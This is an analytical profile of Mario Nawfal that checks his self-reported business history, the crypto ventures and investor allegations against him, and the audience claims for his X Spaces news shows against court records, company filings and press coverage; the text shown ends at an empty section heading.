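# Mario Nawfal: from crypto incubator founder to host and news account on X

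## Who Mario Nawfal is, and the businesses before crypto

Mario Nawfal, born in June 1989, is a Lebanese-Australian entrepreneur who sold kitchen appliances online, moved into cryptocurrency consulting, and then became one of the best-known hosts of live audio and posters of news on X. The social network was called Twitter until July 2023, and Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Nawfal grew up in Australia and took a degree in banking and finance at Monash University. He draws attention mostly for his work on X. Over two days in June 2023, while the Wagner mercenary group was marching on Moscow, the Australian news site Crikey counted 63 posts by Nawfal and close to 30 hours of live audio that he hosted. Musk recommended the coverage to his 144.9 million followers. Much of what is in print about Nawfal's earlier years comes from Nawfal himself, so checking his account of the early businesses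 also helps readers judge how far to trust what he says about himself.

A Space is a live audio broadcast on X that users join as listeners, and the host can admit them as speakers. A news aggregator account, which researchers also call a "news broker", mostly rewrites or reposts what others have reported. A token is a tradable digital unit on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Start-ups often sell tokens to fund a project. An incubator helps start-ups grow, usually in return for a share of them, though some charge fees instead.

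Where no record settles a date, the one given here is Nawfal's own. Nawfal started Froothie, an online shop for blenders and juicers, in 2012 and the Optimum appliance brand in 2013. An incubator called GoGlobal followed in 2016, and International Blockchain Consulting, now IBC Group, in 2017. NFT Technologies, a company built around non-fungible tokens (each of which stands for one particular item, such as a digital picture), dates from 2020 or 2021. In the same period Nawfal started The Roundtable Show on the audio app Clubhouse, and later moved it to Spaces. By the middle of 2023, Nawfal's account had become a running news service with 904,000 followers.

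### Froothie and Optimum

Eventible's *Mario Nawfal*, a profile in a directory of conference speakers, gives the fullest version of the founding story. In 2012 Nawfal had $300 in the bank and was selling blenders door to door. This grew into Froothie Australia, which took in $1 million in its first year and over $10 million in its second, without outside investors. The profile attributes the growth to unconventional marketing, efficient logistics and a team of contractors around the world. Other brands followed from 2014, including HX, Vie and Prestige Home Appliances, and the product range expanded beyond kitchen goods to include e-cigarettes.

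The sales figures come from Nawfal himself. Crikey repeated them with the qualifier "by his telling", and the speaker notes cite no accounts and give no currency. The regulator's notice, the British company register entry and the two court rulings on the business contain no revenue figure for Froothie.

One of those rulings, the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v OmniBlend Australia Pty Ltd* (2015), gives some sense of scale. Nawfal's company was the injured party in the case. He was the sole director of Athena Solutions Pty Ltd, which traded as Froothie and sold a blender called the OmniBlend. A subsidiary of Taiwan Star Industrial made the blender in China, and a rival Australian retailer, OmniBlend Australia, also sold it. In February 2013 Nawfal wrote to the rival's owner, Neal Bowhay, that Athena was seriously considering buying the business,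 and Bowhay named a price of around $1 million. The sale did not happen, and the two retailers entered a price war instead.

Athena offered one model at $201, which Bowhay told Taiwan Star was at or below cost. Taiwan Star then proposed minimum prices for all its Australian distributors. Nawfal objected that a fixed price would reduce sales, later agreed to go up by $10, and kept haggling over who should move first. On 5 April 2013 the supplier told Nawfal that it would provide no more OmniBlend machines because Athena's prices were unreasonable. Australian law forbids suppliers from imposing minimum prices on retailers, a practice called resale price maintenance. OmniBlend Australia admitted having encouraged it, and Justice Beach set a penalty of $17,500. Bowhay also complained by email about Nawfal's marketing, but the court made no finding on those complaints. Nawfal accused Bowhay of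 taking an aggressive approach and of hurting the business by telling customers that Nawfal was rebranding the OmniBlend.

The rival's accounts are on record because the judge had to work out what it could afford to pay. OmniBlend Australia had sales of $329,621 in the financial year to June 2013, which was effectively about six months of trading, and $1,509,436 the following year, more than a third of it from exports. Froothie's second-year sales, at over $10 million, would have been more than six times as large. That is not impossible, since Froothie sold more kinds of machine and charged more for some of them. Bowhay complained that Nawfal was asking $431 for an Optimum 9200, which he considered the same machine as the OmniBlend. Froothie was also expanding abroad. Companies House's *Mario Nawfal*, an entry in the British register, dates Nawfal's directorship of Froothie UK & Ireland to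 February 2014. Froothie also talked of buying a competitor for something like $1 million, a year or so after starting with $300, which suggests that it either had money or wanted to look as if it did. None of this supports the $10 million figure, which remains a claim by an interested party.

The emails in the case also suggest that the claim in the speaker notes that Nawfal "built the Optimum range" overstates his role. Entrepreneur's contributor page, *Mario Nawfal*, ranks Froothie, HX and Optimum among the world's largest kitchen appliance and wellness brands. Taiwan Star sold its blenders both under the OmniBlend name and as unbranded machines for others to label, and when it cut Athena off from the OmniBlend, it promised to keep supplying Optimum machines. So at least some of the early Optimum range was the factory's product with Nawfal's label on it, a common practice in small appliances.

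Froothie's *About Us* describes the company as the exclusive distributor of Optimum and refers to a "strategic partnership" between the two. It does not mention that Froothie's founder, by the account he gives conference organisers, also founded Optimum. The page also gives a different origin story, in which Froothie began by supplying fruit, vegetables and equipment to local cafés and juice bars, with no mention of door-to-door selling. A set of slides from June 2015, Froothie Australia's *Globally Recognized Blenders by Froothie* (2015), also mentions the juice bars, whereas the $300 and the door-to-door selling come from speaker notes and podcast pages from his crypto years. Both stories could be true, since someone selling blenders door to door might also call on juice bars.

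### The 2015 penalty

When Justice Beach gave judgment on 17 August 2015, Froothie was already running a promotion that would lead the same regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), to act against it. From at least 7 August until 23 October, Froothie's website offered the Optimum 9400 blender at a "promo price" of $579, beside a struck-through price of $691. Froothie could not show that it had sold the blender at $691, or even offered it at that price, before the promotion began. The ACCC therefore believed that the advertised saving of $112 was false and issued an infringement notice. Athena Solutions paid $10,800.

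Crikey wrote that the regulator ordered Froothie to pay for "wrongly claiming" a markdown, which is slightly too strong. The ACCC can issue such a notice when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a company has broken consumer law. Payment is not an admission, and no court ruled on the price. The notice is good evidence for the narrower claim that Froothie advertised a discount from a price it could not document.

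### The Juicero case

The American arm of the business, Froothie USA, had a more serious dispute. It was the exclusive US distributor of the Juisir, a juice press from the Shanghai company iTaste. The Juisir competed with a $400 press from Juicero, a San Francisco start-up. Juicero's press squeezed sealed packs of fruit and vegetables that customers had to buy from the company, while the Juisir used reusable bags that owners filled themselves. Juicero sued on 6 April 2017, alleging unfair competition and infringement of its patent, trademark and trade dress (the distinctive look of a product). In May it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the Juisir off the American market until a trial.

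Juicero's lawsuit did reach court, although Crikey says it "never eventuated" because the company went bust. Juicero's board voted on 31 August 2017 to suspend sales, and Kowitt (2017), in *The Maker of the Infamous $400 Juicer Is Shutting Down*, reported the closure the next day. Five weeks later, Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied the company a preliminary injunction (*Order Denying Juicero Inc.'s Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2017). To get one, Juicero had to show that it would probably suffer harm that money could not later repair. With nothing left on sale, it argued that a competing product would lower the value of its patent to a buyer. Freeman found this speculative because Juicero had no evidence of any buyers, and damages could cover any loss.

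Judge Freeman leaned towards Juicero on the patent itself. The claim at issue covers a juicer that presses a compressible cartridge without the food or juice touching the pressing parts. The defendants argued that a "cartridge" had to be sealed and, though compressible, rigid, which would have put the Juisir's bags outside the claim. Freeman thought that reading too narrow. She saw "a high likelihood" that Juicero would prove infringement, and she was not persuaded that earlier inventions made the patent obvious and therefore invalid. These views were provisional, formed to decide one motion, and were not a finding that Froothie had infringed the patent.

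The suit also continued for almost three years after Juicero went out of business. RPX's summary of the court docket, *Juicero, Inc. v. iTaste Co. et al*, lists the case as closed on 6 July 2020, after 1,188 days, and gives no outcome.

By 2023 Nawfal had long since turned to crypto. He told Crikey that year that he had left Froothie but still owned all of it. He presumably meant that he no longer ran it day to day, because Companies House lists him as an active director of the British arm. A note signed "Mario" on the Froothie page gives the general manager more credit than the founder for where the company now stands.

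### Dates, ages and speaker notes

Biographies of Nawfal disagree about when his businesses were founded. Crikey and the speaker notes date Froothie to 2012, while others say 2013. The Federal Court of Australia judgment supports 2012, or the first days of 2013 at the latest, because Bowhay was already complaining to the supplier about Nawfal's advertising of Optimum blenders on 16 January 2013. That also leaves little time for Optimum to have been founded in 2013. The Entrepreneur page dates NFT Technologies to 2020, and the speaker notes date it to 2021.

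Sources disagree about Nawfal's age. Crikey gave it as 29 in June 2023, which implies a birth in 1993 or 1994, but Companies House lists his date of birth as June 1989, which would have made him about 34. The register is the better authority, and its date is consistent with the Evolvepreneur Podcast Show's *Mario Nawfal* (2019), in which he starts his first business at 22. With a June 1989 birth, that would be between mid-2011 and mid-2012, which fits the founding story. If he had been born in 1994, he would not have turned 22 until 2016, after the price war, the judgment and the penalty.

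The self-descriptions are reasonably reliable on dates but much less so on how large anything was. The Integrate and Ignite podcast page *Getting to know your customers isn't easy; it should always be evolving* gives the $300, the $1 million and the $10 million in nearly the same words as Eventible, including the phrase "efficient logistical systems". Both pages also say IBC became the authority in its industry "in less than a year", although the Eventible text continues to 2021. Where the $10 million appears on several sites, it probably comes from a single text.

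The number forty also appears in claims about different businesses. According to the speaker notes, IBC has experts in over 40 countries. The Evolvepreneur Podcast Show describes the Athena Group, Nawfal's name for his companies taken together, as operating in more than 40 countries, and another podcast, Thinking Inside the Box's *Mario Nawfal*, adds that the group has more than 15 companies. According to the Froothie page, Optimum's kitchen appliances have reached over 40 countries. These claims may all be true, but a consultancy's network of experts, a conglomerate and a blender brand would not ordinarily reach the same number of countries, so the figure is not much use for measuring any of them.

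The chronology in Eventible's speaker notes runs from 2012 to 2021 but has no entry for the penalty or the Juicero suit. Speaker notes are promotional, so these omissions are not surprising.

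## The crypto businesses in company records and investors' accounts

At least one of Nawfal's crypto businesses is easier to check than his blender sales. NFT Technologies sold shares to the public in Canada, so it had to publish accounts, including its dealings with its chief executive. IBC Group is private, and outsiders know about it partly from Nawfal and partly from documents and complaints that a YouTube investigator called Upper Echelon gathered around the turn of 2023.

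### What IBC Group sells

In Cointelegraph's *Mario Nawfal on the power and pressure of his massive social media*, a podcast recorded on 21 June 2024, Nawfal said that IBC started as a consultancy in 2017, turned to marketing in the next crypto boom, and by 2024 had become "more of a media company" that also invested in start-ups. He said the firm "got scammed" in 2018 and almost went to zero. His biography in Shrimp Tank Podcast's *The Future of the Metaverse with Mario Nawfal* (2022) lists its offshoots: a venture capital fund, an accounting firm for blockchain companies, a cannabis and hemp consultancy, and a lab for buying and incubating NFT projects.

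A crypto start-up could therefore get advice from IBC on launching a token, promotion on social media, a place on one of Nawfal's shows, and sometimes an investment. The exposure alone can move prices. Nawfal told Cointelegraph about a Space he had just hosted, which he said nobody had sponsored, on a token called DJT. The token's price roughly doubled while listeners waited for him to confirm that the Trump family was involved, and dropped when he reported that the family denied it.

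An incubator that takes shares in its start-ups makes money only if some of them grow. One that charges fees is paid by the start-up at the outset, and its profit is the fee minus the cost of the work. Payment in tokens falls between the two. An incubator that can sell its tokens at once needs the price to hold up only briefly, while one that must keep them for a year or more has an interest closer to a shareholder's. Nawfal said IBC took either tokens or cash, and that almost all its holdings in venture-backed projects were locked for a period. He called memecoins, which usually have no product and trade on a joke or a celebrity's name, "a different ball game". He also said IBC always disclosed when a project had paid it.

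Upper Echelon gave a less flattering account, which reached a wider audience in mid-2023 through *Twitter Spaces host Mario Nawfal’s dubious crypto dealings*, an article on the crypto news site Protos. According to Upper Echelon, IBC charged many of the start-ups in its incubator for marketing and social media management instead of investing in them. Upper Echelon also alleged that IBC often claimed to sell these services at cost while adding a large markup, and that some of the promotion consisted of bot engagement, fake followers and repetitive comments. Charging fees is legitimate, so the first allegation is mainly a complaint about the word "incubator". The alleged markup is more serious, because a client who believes it is paying cost price has no reason to look for a cheaper supplier.

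Figures are available for one client, Faith Tribe. Protos reports that Nawfal admitted on video to collecting $2 million from it, while IBC put in $8,000 and a few weeks of work. IBC's spending was 0.4% of the fee, but its profit margin may have been lower than 99.6%, since staff time also costs money and tokens paid as a fee can lose much of their value before they are sold. Protos does not say how Faith Tribe paid or what IBC had promised. A client may also knowingly pay a high price for access to an audience. The figures show how profitable the fee model could be, but they would point to deception only if IBC had claimed to charge Faith Tribe cost price, which Protos does not report.

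### NFT Technologies

Nawfal's biographies disagree on when NFT Technologies was founded, but 2021 fits the company's filings better than 2020. According to its *Condensed Interim Financial Statements* (2022), the legal entity dates from 2016, when it was a numbered company in British Columbia. At the end of 2020 it had one share and one dollar of capital, and it took the name NFT Technologies on 18 March 2021.

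Nawfal was chief executive from 2021. That April the company granted him 2,000,000 restricted share units, each of which becomes an ordinary share when it vests. Half vested immediately, and the rest were to vest in three instalments on set dates up to April 2023.

NFT Technologies began trading on Canada's Neo Exchange on 25 May 2022, under the symbol "NFT". Its announcement described a business that developed technology, invested in digital assets and advised others on launching NFTs (NFT Technologies, 2022). Investors had paid C$1.00 a share in March, but according to Protos the price was C$0.70 by 30 May. In September the company sold new shares at C$0.15. Over the first nine months of 2022 it lost C$6.1 million on revenue of C$953,000, and its cash fell from C$3.9 million to C$465,000.

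#### Payments to Nawfal's company

Upper Echelon obtained invoices IBC had sent to NFT Technologies while Nawfal ran both. Protos calls the prices generous and says one line read "Promoting the Roundtable", which would mean a listed company was paying to advertise its chief executive's show. Upper Echelon could not confirm that IBC had performed all the services, and said some NFT Technologies employees had objected to paying.

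The accounts support part of this. NFT Technologies disclosed that it paid an entity controlled by its former chief executive C$209,389 for development, marketing and consulting in the nine months to September 2021, and C$199,438 in the same months of 2022. The company did not name the entity in the accounts, though IBC is the obvious candidate. The payments had stopped by the third quarter of 2022, which fits the 1 June date of the last invoice that Protos mentions. At the end of September, the company still had C$44,898 on its books in prepayments to the entity for development work.

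Such payments are common in small companies, and the rules require them to be disclosed. The 2022 sum was under 4% of operating expenses, too small to explain the losses. The accounts cannot show whether the prices were fair.

Nawfal also sold NFT Technologies his stake in Realfevr, a Portuguese company with a token called FEVR. According to NFT Technologies' *Management's Discussion & Analysis* (2022), he received 833,333 new shares, valued at C$500,000, in January 2022. By September NFT Technologies had written off C$395,893 of that, about 79%, because the token had fallen. At the end of the year it instead valued the stake using the price at which Realfevr had recently raised money, which added C$819,730 to the original C$500,000. The stake had therefore lost most of its value or more than doubled, depending on the method, and neither figure is a price at which NFT Technologies sold it.

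#### The change of chief executive

On 7 July 2022, NFT Tech announced that it was buying a studio called Run It Wild and that the studio's founder, Adam De Cata, would immediately replace Nawfal as chief executive. Nawfal would stay on as a strategic adviser. Protos, which misdates the announcement to 7 June, says investors pushed Nawfal out and made him give up 666,667 share units.

NFT Technologies cancelled 666,667 units on 20 July because Nawfal, its former chief executive, had forfeited them. He had already received 1,333,333 shares from the same grant, and the cancelled units were exactly those that had not yet vested. They would have been worth about C$467,000 at the late May share price and C$100,000 at the September price. Executives who leave a company commonly lose unvested units, so the forfeiture is not in itself evidence of a dismissal. However, the company could have let the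 units keep vesting while Nawfal advised it, and he may have had to give them up as a condition of his exit.

Nawfal does not seem to have publicly explained why he left. The closest thing to an explanation is the biography that the Shrimp Tank Podcast published that December, which says he "stepped up as CEO" in 2021 and that the company went public in 2022, but does not mention that he had left the post five months before. A year later, NFT Technologies' *Management's Discussion & Analysis* (2023) still described him as a strategic adviser, but the sentence is almost the same as in the 2022 report and may have been carried over.

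#### After Nawfal

De Cata was also leaving by August 2023, along with his studio, after what the company called "diverging opinions in management". The company had C$24,276 in cash at the end of June and planned to move into generative AI. In June 2024 the British Columbia Securities Commission, the provincial regulator, banned trading in the shares because the company had not filed its 2023 accounts. The shares left the Canadian exchange that November. The company, now called Stable Infrastructure, eventually filed the missing accounts, and the regulator lifted the ban on 2 February 2026, according to Stable Infrastructure (2026).

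This order concerned paperwork for a period after Nawfal's time as chief executive, and it is not a finding against him. The collapse in the share price is also weak evidence about his management. The company reported that trading in NFTs fell by more than 95% in 2022, and a firm whose whole business was NFTs would have struggled under any chief executive.

### The fund for early token sales

The fund grew out of BitClout, a social network with its own token, CLOUT. BitClout set up profiles of celebrities without their consent, and its token's price rose automatically as people bought more of it, which favoured early buyers. According to Protos, Nawfal built up a large holding by promoting the network's tokens and used it to start what he called the DESO IDO fund, after the network's later name, Decentralized Social. An IDO, or "initial dex offering", is the first sale of a new token on a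 decentralised exchange, where software handles the trades and buyers hope to purchase the token before its price rises.

According to a document that Upper Echelon obtained, people who put money into the fund were probably lending it to IBC. IBC would use the loans to buy tokens, pay lenders 20% of the profit and keep 80%. It would pay nothing for the first three months after the money arrived or after the agreement ended. Protos also says that Nawfal had signed a guarantee to return the sum originally lent.

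Whether these terms were reasonable depends heavily on the guarantee. The table shows a $10,000 loan under four outcomes, leaving out the three months without interest.

| What happens to the tokens | Value of the $10,000 | Lender gets if IBC honours the guarantee | Lender gets if IBC only returns what is left | IBC's result if it honours the guarantee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| They double | $20,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 gain |
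| They rise by half | $15,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $4,000 gain |
| They fall by 20% | $8,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 loss |
| They fall by 73% | $2,667 | $10,000 | $2,667 | $7,333 loss |

It is fair enough for IBC to take most of the gains under the guarantee, because it also takes the losses. Without the guarantee, lenders bear any loss in full but receive only a fifth of any profit. A lender who lost $2,000 on one such loan would need the tokens to double on the next one to break even.

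The last two rows use the fund's own results, as Upper Echelon reported them. A "Family and Friends" pool took in about $750,000 and lost about $150,000 of it, or 20%. A $30,000 purchase of tokens in a project called DeliqFinance returned $8,000, a loss of 73%. Gains on a few other tokens did not cover the losses.

That would still have left about $600,000, enough to repay lenders 80 cents on the dollar even if IBC added no money of its own. A trading loss of that size cannot explain why some lenders say they got nothing back. But the worst complaints seem to come from a separate part of the fund, which was open to the public from $1,000 and has no trading results. Its group on the messaging app Telegram had 57 members. Protos says only a few investors got their money back, while most wrote it off as a "rug pull", crypto slang for a scheme whose promoters take the money and vanish. Nawfal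 and a partner reportedly went silent in the group for long stretches.

Protos could not establish whether Nawfal later repaid the lenders or settled with them another way. Upper Echelon had stopped investigating five months before the article appeared, so the information was already out of date in 2023.

### Upper Echelon's investigation and Nawfal's replies

Upper Echelon published a 19-minute video, *Mario Nawfal - Scams, Lies, and Fame*, on 16 November 2022, when the bankruptcy of the crypto exchange FTX was bringing Nawfal's shows a large audience. The video's description is more cautious than its title, saying that Nawfal "might be" as deceptive as the people he was criticising. The description also links to threads about Nawfal by two accounts on X.

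Most of the later coverage relies on this investigation. Protos drew on it for the invoices, the markups and the fund, and The Deep Dive's *Who is Mario Nawfal* repeated much of the Protos article, including the wrong date for the new chief executive. The three together are therefore not much stronger evidence than Upper Echelon alone. The company filings are a better test. They confirm the number of share units and that a Nawfal company was paid, which is some reason to think Upper Echelon's documents were genuine. There is no comparable public record for the fund.

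Nawfal defended his decisions in a video of his own. His lawyer then sent Upper Echelon a cease-and-desist letter, threatening to have YouTube remove its videos under American copyright law. Upper Echelon threatened to countersue and filed an ethics complaint against the lawyer with the California bar. Protos says Nawfal backed down and sent proof that he had fired the lawyer and was trying to get his money back.

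He has continued to deny wrongdoing. "I've got no skeletons I'm worried about," he said in a Space. On 25 June 2023 he wrote on X that he could live with people spreading facts to cancel him, but that "spreading lies is a red line", according to The Deep Dive. A year later he told Cointelegraph that the critical articles were "hit pieces" by journalists hostile to Musk. That would not explain Upper Echelon's criticism, which was about crypto. He did not address the invoices or the loans in any of these remarks.

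Protos cites no court judgment or regulator's finding on the fund, the markups or Faith Tribe, so these remain allegations. Someone may still have sued or complained to a regulator, since disputes over sums like these often end in private settlements.

### The ROSS token

In March 2025 Nawfal's crypto account on X, RoundtableSpace, promoted a token called ROSS, supposedly connected to the streamer Adin Ross. It soon deleted the post but shared the token's address the next day. ROSS reached a market capitalisation (the price multiplied by the number of tokens) of $7 million before the price crashed.

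According to Protos' *Mario Nawfal can’t shake doubts over shady ROSS token promo*, Nawfal said another X user had persuaded a member of his team to promote a fake token. He said that neither he nor IBC had approved either post, and that the team had deleted "the post" within four minutes and immediately withdrawn access from all 25 people who could post from the account. IBC promised legal action against the team members involved. The team had also warned twice before the token's launch that it had no partnership with the streamer.

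Many users did not believe this, mainly because there had been two promotions. An investigator known as Dethective said the people behind the ROSS promotion had also been behind a $32 million token that Nawfal's account had promoted weeks earlier and that had collapsed too.

A rogue or gullible employee is a plausible explanation, since 25 people could post and Nawfal had said in 2024 that he left most of his posting to staff. The timing fits this explanation less well. If the team had withdrawn everyone's access right after the first post, nobody should have been able to publish the second, so the withdrawal probably came after both. Knowing who sold ROSS near the top would help more in establishing responsibility than either side's statements, but Protos does not identify the sellers.

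The episode also undercut a warning Nawfal had given his followers in June 2024, that a project was not working with IBC unless IBC had publicly said so. Anyone who applied that rule to ROSS would have taken the post from Nawfal's own account as confirmation.

### IBC's size and its move into AI

The most recent figures for IBC's size are Nawfal's own, from the same 2024 interview with Cointelegraph, and are now two and a half years old. He said that each week the firm spoke with 50 to 70 crypto projects and invested in or worked with 20 to 30. That would be more than a thousand a year, which sounds more like an advertising agency's client list than an incubator's intake. He also said that 10 to 15 people, or slightly more, worked on posts for X alone.

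Nawfal also said that "we've raised capital at $100 million valuation" and that they were looking at going public in 2025. He was talking about the political side of the business, so the valuation may not cover all of IBC. A valuation is the estimated worth of a whole business, not the amount raised.

Crypto still made up most of the business, with AI second. Nawfal presented the AI work, like the political coverage, as a hedge against the next crash in crypto prices, but gave no company names or sums for it.

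## The live shows, from Clubhouse to X Spaces

The Roundtable Show was an early hit on Clubhouse, according to Crikey, until the company suspended Nawfal. One interviewer blamed "jealousy, envy and cancel culture". A sympathetic post on the forum Indie Hackers blamed another user, who had allegedly organised a wave of reports against people on the app. Both versions favour Nawfal and neither gives Clubhouse's reason, so the suspension is poor evidence about his conduct either way.

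By November 2022 he was running the show on Twitter Spaces. Twitter suited the show better because the audio sat beside the posts that advertised it, and many of the people in the news already had accounts and could join from their phones.

### From FTX to the news

Late on Friday 11 November 2022, someone began draining hundreds of millions of dollars from wallets belonging to the bankrupt exchange FTX. Nawfal opened a Space about it. Musk, who had owned Twitter for about two weeks, joined at around 2:30 in the morning, New York time, when over 60,000 people were listening, according to a CoinDesk story that Cryptonewz (2022) reposted. Musk said he had never heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, until people started mentioning him. CriptoNoticias adds that Musk told listeners to keep their crypto in offline wallets and not on exchanges.

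Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, invited Musk, who was unsure he had much to add. Nawfal told Cointelegraph in 2024 that he had not invited Musk to the first two Spaces Musk joined, which fits this account. NPR's *How Elon Musk's favorite news influencer is capitalizing on his clout* (2025) says Nawfal gained tens of thousands of followers from Musk's appearance and from promoting it heavily.

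In a later FTX broadcast, listed as *FTX (SBF) Collapse Revelations You Won't Believe*, a guest described an eight-month private investigation into the company and its shareholders. Bankman-Fried later came on, spoke of a "real failure of oversight management" and dodged the harder questions. According to crypto.news' *Sam Bankman-Fried says he ‘feels bad’ about FTX fiasco*, he revealed nothing the press had not already covered. Nawfal had secured a much sought-after guest, but an open panel is not an especially good way to cross-examine someone who has decided what to say.

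On 15 November, three days after Musk's first visit, a missile exploded in Poland near the Ukrainian border, and Nawfal hosted a Space on it. "Suddenly a lot of non-crypto people came in and started listening," he told NPR. He realised that the format had potential beyond crypto, and got the idea of covering other subjects for at least part of the day.

Within weeks of the FTX broadcast, the show had largely moved away from crypto. The podcast directory Chartable lists 24 recordings published between 17 December 2022 and 12 January 2023, a few of them apparent duplicates. Only two are about crypto. Nine are about Twitter itself, including six on the "Twitter Files", internal company documents that Musk, Twitter's new owner, had given to selected journalists. The show covered some of the files live as they came out, so Musk's company was supplying much of its material. Five recordings concern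 the influencer Andrew Tate, mostly his arrest, and others cover Covid vaccines, Julian Assange and the storming of government buildings in Brazil.

The podcast feed may have left out routine crypto shows. Nawfal said in 2024 that most of his Spaces were still about crypto, and he has kept hosting both crypto and non-crypto shows since. By mid-2023 he had added a second show, Crypto Town Hall, probably the one he described to Cointelegraph as a joint venture with two other crypto broadcasters, Scott Melker and Ran Neuner.

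### How the show is run

The host of a Space can appoint co-hosts to help manage it, and any listener can press a button to ask to speak. Nawfal compared this with cable news on which every viewer could ask to go on air. His producers look at the profiles of people who ask, and at private messages from others, and admit speakers one by one until there is a panel. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman joined this way during the coverage of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, as did the investor Mark Cuban.

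This works very well for a financial panic, since the people with money at stake are often already on X and eager to talk. It works less well for a war, because a profile can confirm that a speaker is Bill Ackman but not that an unknown caller has seen a column of tanks.

The shows can run for long hours because a co-host can carry on while the host sleeps, and speakers come and go. Nawfal said in 2024 that his team put on five to seven shows a day on X and that he was absent from 90 to 95% of them. Moderators he had trained often hosted from his account, so someone else may have hosted a Space listed under his name. He said he most enjoyed hosting the big breaking stories himself.

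### The Wagner mutiny

The Wagner broadcasts of June 2023 were an extreme example of the format. Nawfal had already given marathon coverage that week to the Titan, the submersible that disappeared on its way to the wreck of the Titanic. When Wagner's troops turned towards Moscow, his account put out 63 posts and close to 30 hours of audio over two days, by Crikey's count. That averages about one post every 46 minutes, with a Space live more than 60% of the time if none overlapped. Much of the written material came from Wagner's Telegram channel or other people's reporting.

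Musk recommended one of Nawfal's posts, writing, "Best coverage of the situation I've seen so far is from Mario." The post carried an unconfirmed report that Vladimir Putin had fled. The report was based on flight tracking of a private jet, which doesn't show who was on board. Nawfal told Crikey that his team had sources it trusted, always labelled information from unfamiliar sources as unverified, and let the audience decide.

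That is harder to do in audio than in writing, where a label stays attached to a post. Someone who joins a broadcast five minutes after the host gives a warning won't hear it. Corrections also miss people, because many who heard the original claim in an all-day broadcast will have left before anyone withdraws it.

#### Checking the follower count

Crikey reported that Nawfal gained more than 300,000 followers over the two days and had 904,000 at the end, which implies a rise of about 50%. This is consistent with NPR's figure of over 50%, but NPR says the followers arrived in one day. Most of them may well have come in the day after Musk's post. On 24 June, a critic quoted by The Deep Dive complained that Nawfal had gained over 100,000 in two hours.

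Another critic asked how any account could gain 400,000 followers in a few days. Musk's recommendation is enough to explain it, since 300,000 is only about one in 480 of the followers Musk had at the time. Some of the new followers may have been fake, but the size of the jump is no reason to suspect it.

The Deep Dive also mentions a screenshot of what it presents as a private message from Nawfal to Musk, asking for someone at Twitter who could help "scale the show". It does not establish whether Twitter helped.

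### What 18 million tune-ins means

Crikey reported that 18 million people tuned in to the Wagner Spaces, but did not give a source for the number. It probably counts tune-ins rather than people. Tune-ins are a running total of everyone who joins, so someone who listened to four of the Spaces would count four times in the combined total, and someone who opened one by accident would count as much as someone who stayed all night. The total may also include people who played the recordings afterwards.

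A broadcaster would want to know how many were listening at a given moment. That depends on how long people stayed:

average audience = tune-ins × average stay ÷ total length of the broadcasts

For 18 million tune-ins and 30 hours, with no overlapping Spaces and no replays, the formula gives the following.

| Average stay | Average number listening at one moment |
|---|---:|
| 1 minute | 10,000 |
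| 5 minutes | 50,000 |
| 20 minutes | 200,000 |
| 1 hour | 600,000 |

If the Wagner Spaces had averaged 60,000 listeners, as many as CoinDesk reported when Musk joined the FTX Space, the average stay would have been six minutes. That seems plausible for people checking on a mutiny between other things. The 18 million figure is good evidence that many accounts tuned in, but we can't tell from it how many people followed the story through Nawfal, let alone whether they believed what they heard.

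Nawfal made far grander claims about his audience. He told Cointelegraph that "every single person in the world" was listening during the mutiny, and that his show was the main source of information globally. He also said that people in Israel had told him they followed his Spaces during the Gaza war to know when to go to their shelters. He was presumably exaggerating for effect when he said the whole world was listening. But if people did rely on his show to decide when to shelter, that is a stronger reason for caution about unverified reports than anything his critics have said.

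#### The "largest show on X"

In 2025, NPR reported that Nawfal billed his show as the "Largest Show on X" in his profile. His Apple Podcasts page repeats the claim and adds that the show reaches "millions of people a week". IBC Group uses a similar claim in its sales pitch, offering clients the influence of "the largest platform on X".

Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a show and how size is measured. Nawfal's team might well lead in hours of live audio, since few others can produce five to seven shows a day. It might not lead in average audience or in views of recorded video, where Tucker Carlson would be an obvious rival. Jonathan DeYoung, who interviewed Nawfal for Cointelegraph, had reason to be generous when introducing his guest, but he credited him only with "some of the biggest Spaces" and the biggest one devoted to crypto and related technology. He put the live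 audience in the thousands, which he called rare for a Space.

The claim of "millions of people a week" is easier to test. At five to seven shows a day, two million tune-ins a week would require between about 41,000 and 57,000 per show. That is achievable if listeners come and go quickly, and easily so in a week with major news such as a mutiny. But regular listeners would be counted repeatedly, so the number of different people would be lower, perhaps much lower. The claim to be the largest is still Nawfal's own, with no stated measure.

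### The allegation of fake listeners

Around the time of the Wagner broadcasts, Protos reported "many allegations" that Nawfal was paying for fake engagement. Its evidence on the Spaces was that large numbers of dubious-looking foreign accounts joined them punctually and that the number of listeners was similar from day to day.

Neither is strong evidence on its own, because regular listeners to a daily programme also arrive on time and crypto has followers in most countries. Protos published no counts, no list of accounts and no comparison with other popular Spaces. A steady audience would be suspicious only if it didn't shrink on days when real interest should have collapsed.

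Frank Heijdenrijk says he was Nawfal's chief marketing officer, and he posted what he described as his agreement with IBC. In posts that The Deep Dive reproduced, he said Nawfal "started botting" in September 2022. He attached a screenshot of what he described as a report from an engagement provider, covering 291 boosted posts with an average of 469 "seeded" accounts on each. If each account acted once per post, that would be about 136,000 fake likes, reposts or replies.

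If genuine, the report is evidence that someone bought engagement for posts. It does not show that anyone bought listeners, though someone who bought engagement might be more willing to buy listeners too. Screenshots are easy to fake, and Heijdenrijk was in a dispute with Nawfal over money. Heijdenrijk wrote that Nawfal had accused him of extortion, and responded that he was only asking for what was his. Chet Long, who also says he worked for Nawfal, alleged "mass botting" too, but The Deep Dive quotes no evidence from him.

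As described earlier, Nawfal answered his critics that weekend with a general complaint about lies. His reply did not address the screenshot or the accounts in his Spaces.

X could settle most of this by checking its own records for when each account was created, when it joined and left each Space, and whether groups of accounts shared devices or internet addresses. Bought listeners would tend to arrive together, stay for similar lengths of time and rarely do anything else on the site. Their number would barely change during a show, while the number of real listeners would rise and fall with the news. Outsiders could do a rougher check by recording the visible listeners at intervals over several weeks and comparing them with those of a similar show.

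Even clear evidence of bots would not show who paid for them. A sponsor, an employee or an enemy can buy bots for someone else's broadcast, and only the provider's invoices or payment records would identify the buyer.

### Sponsors and the AI shows

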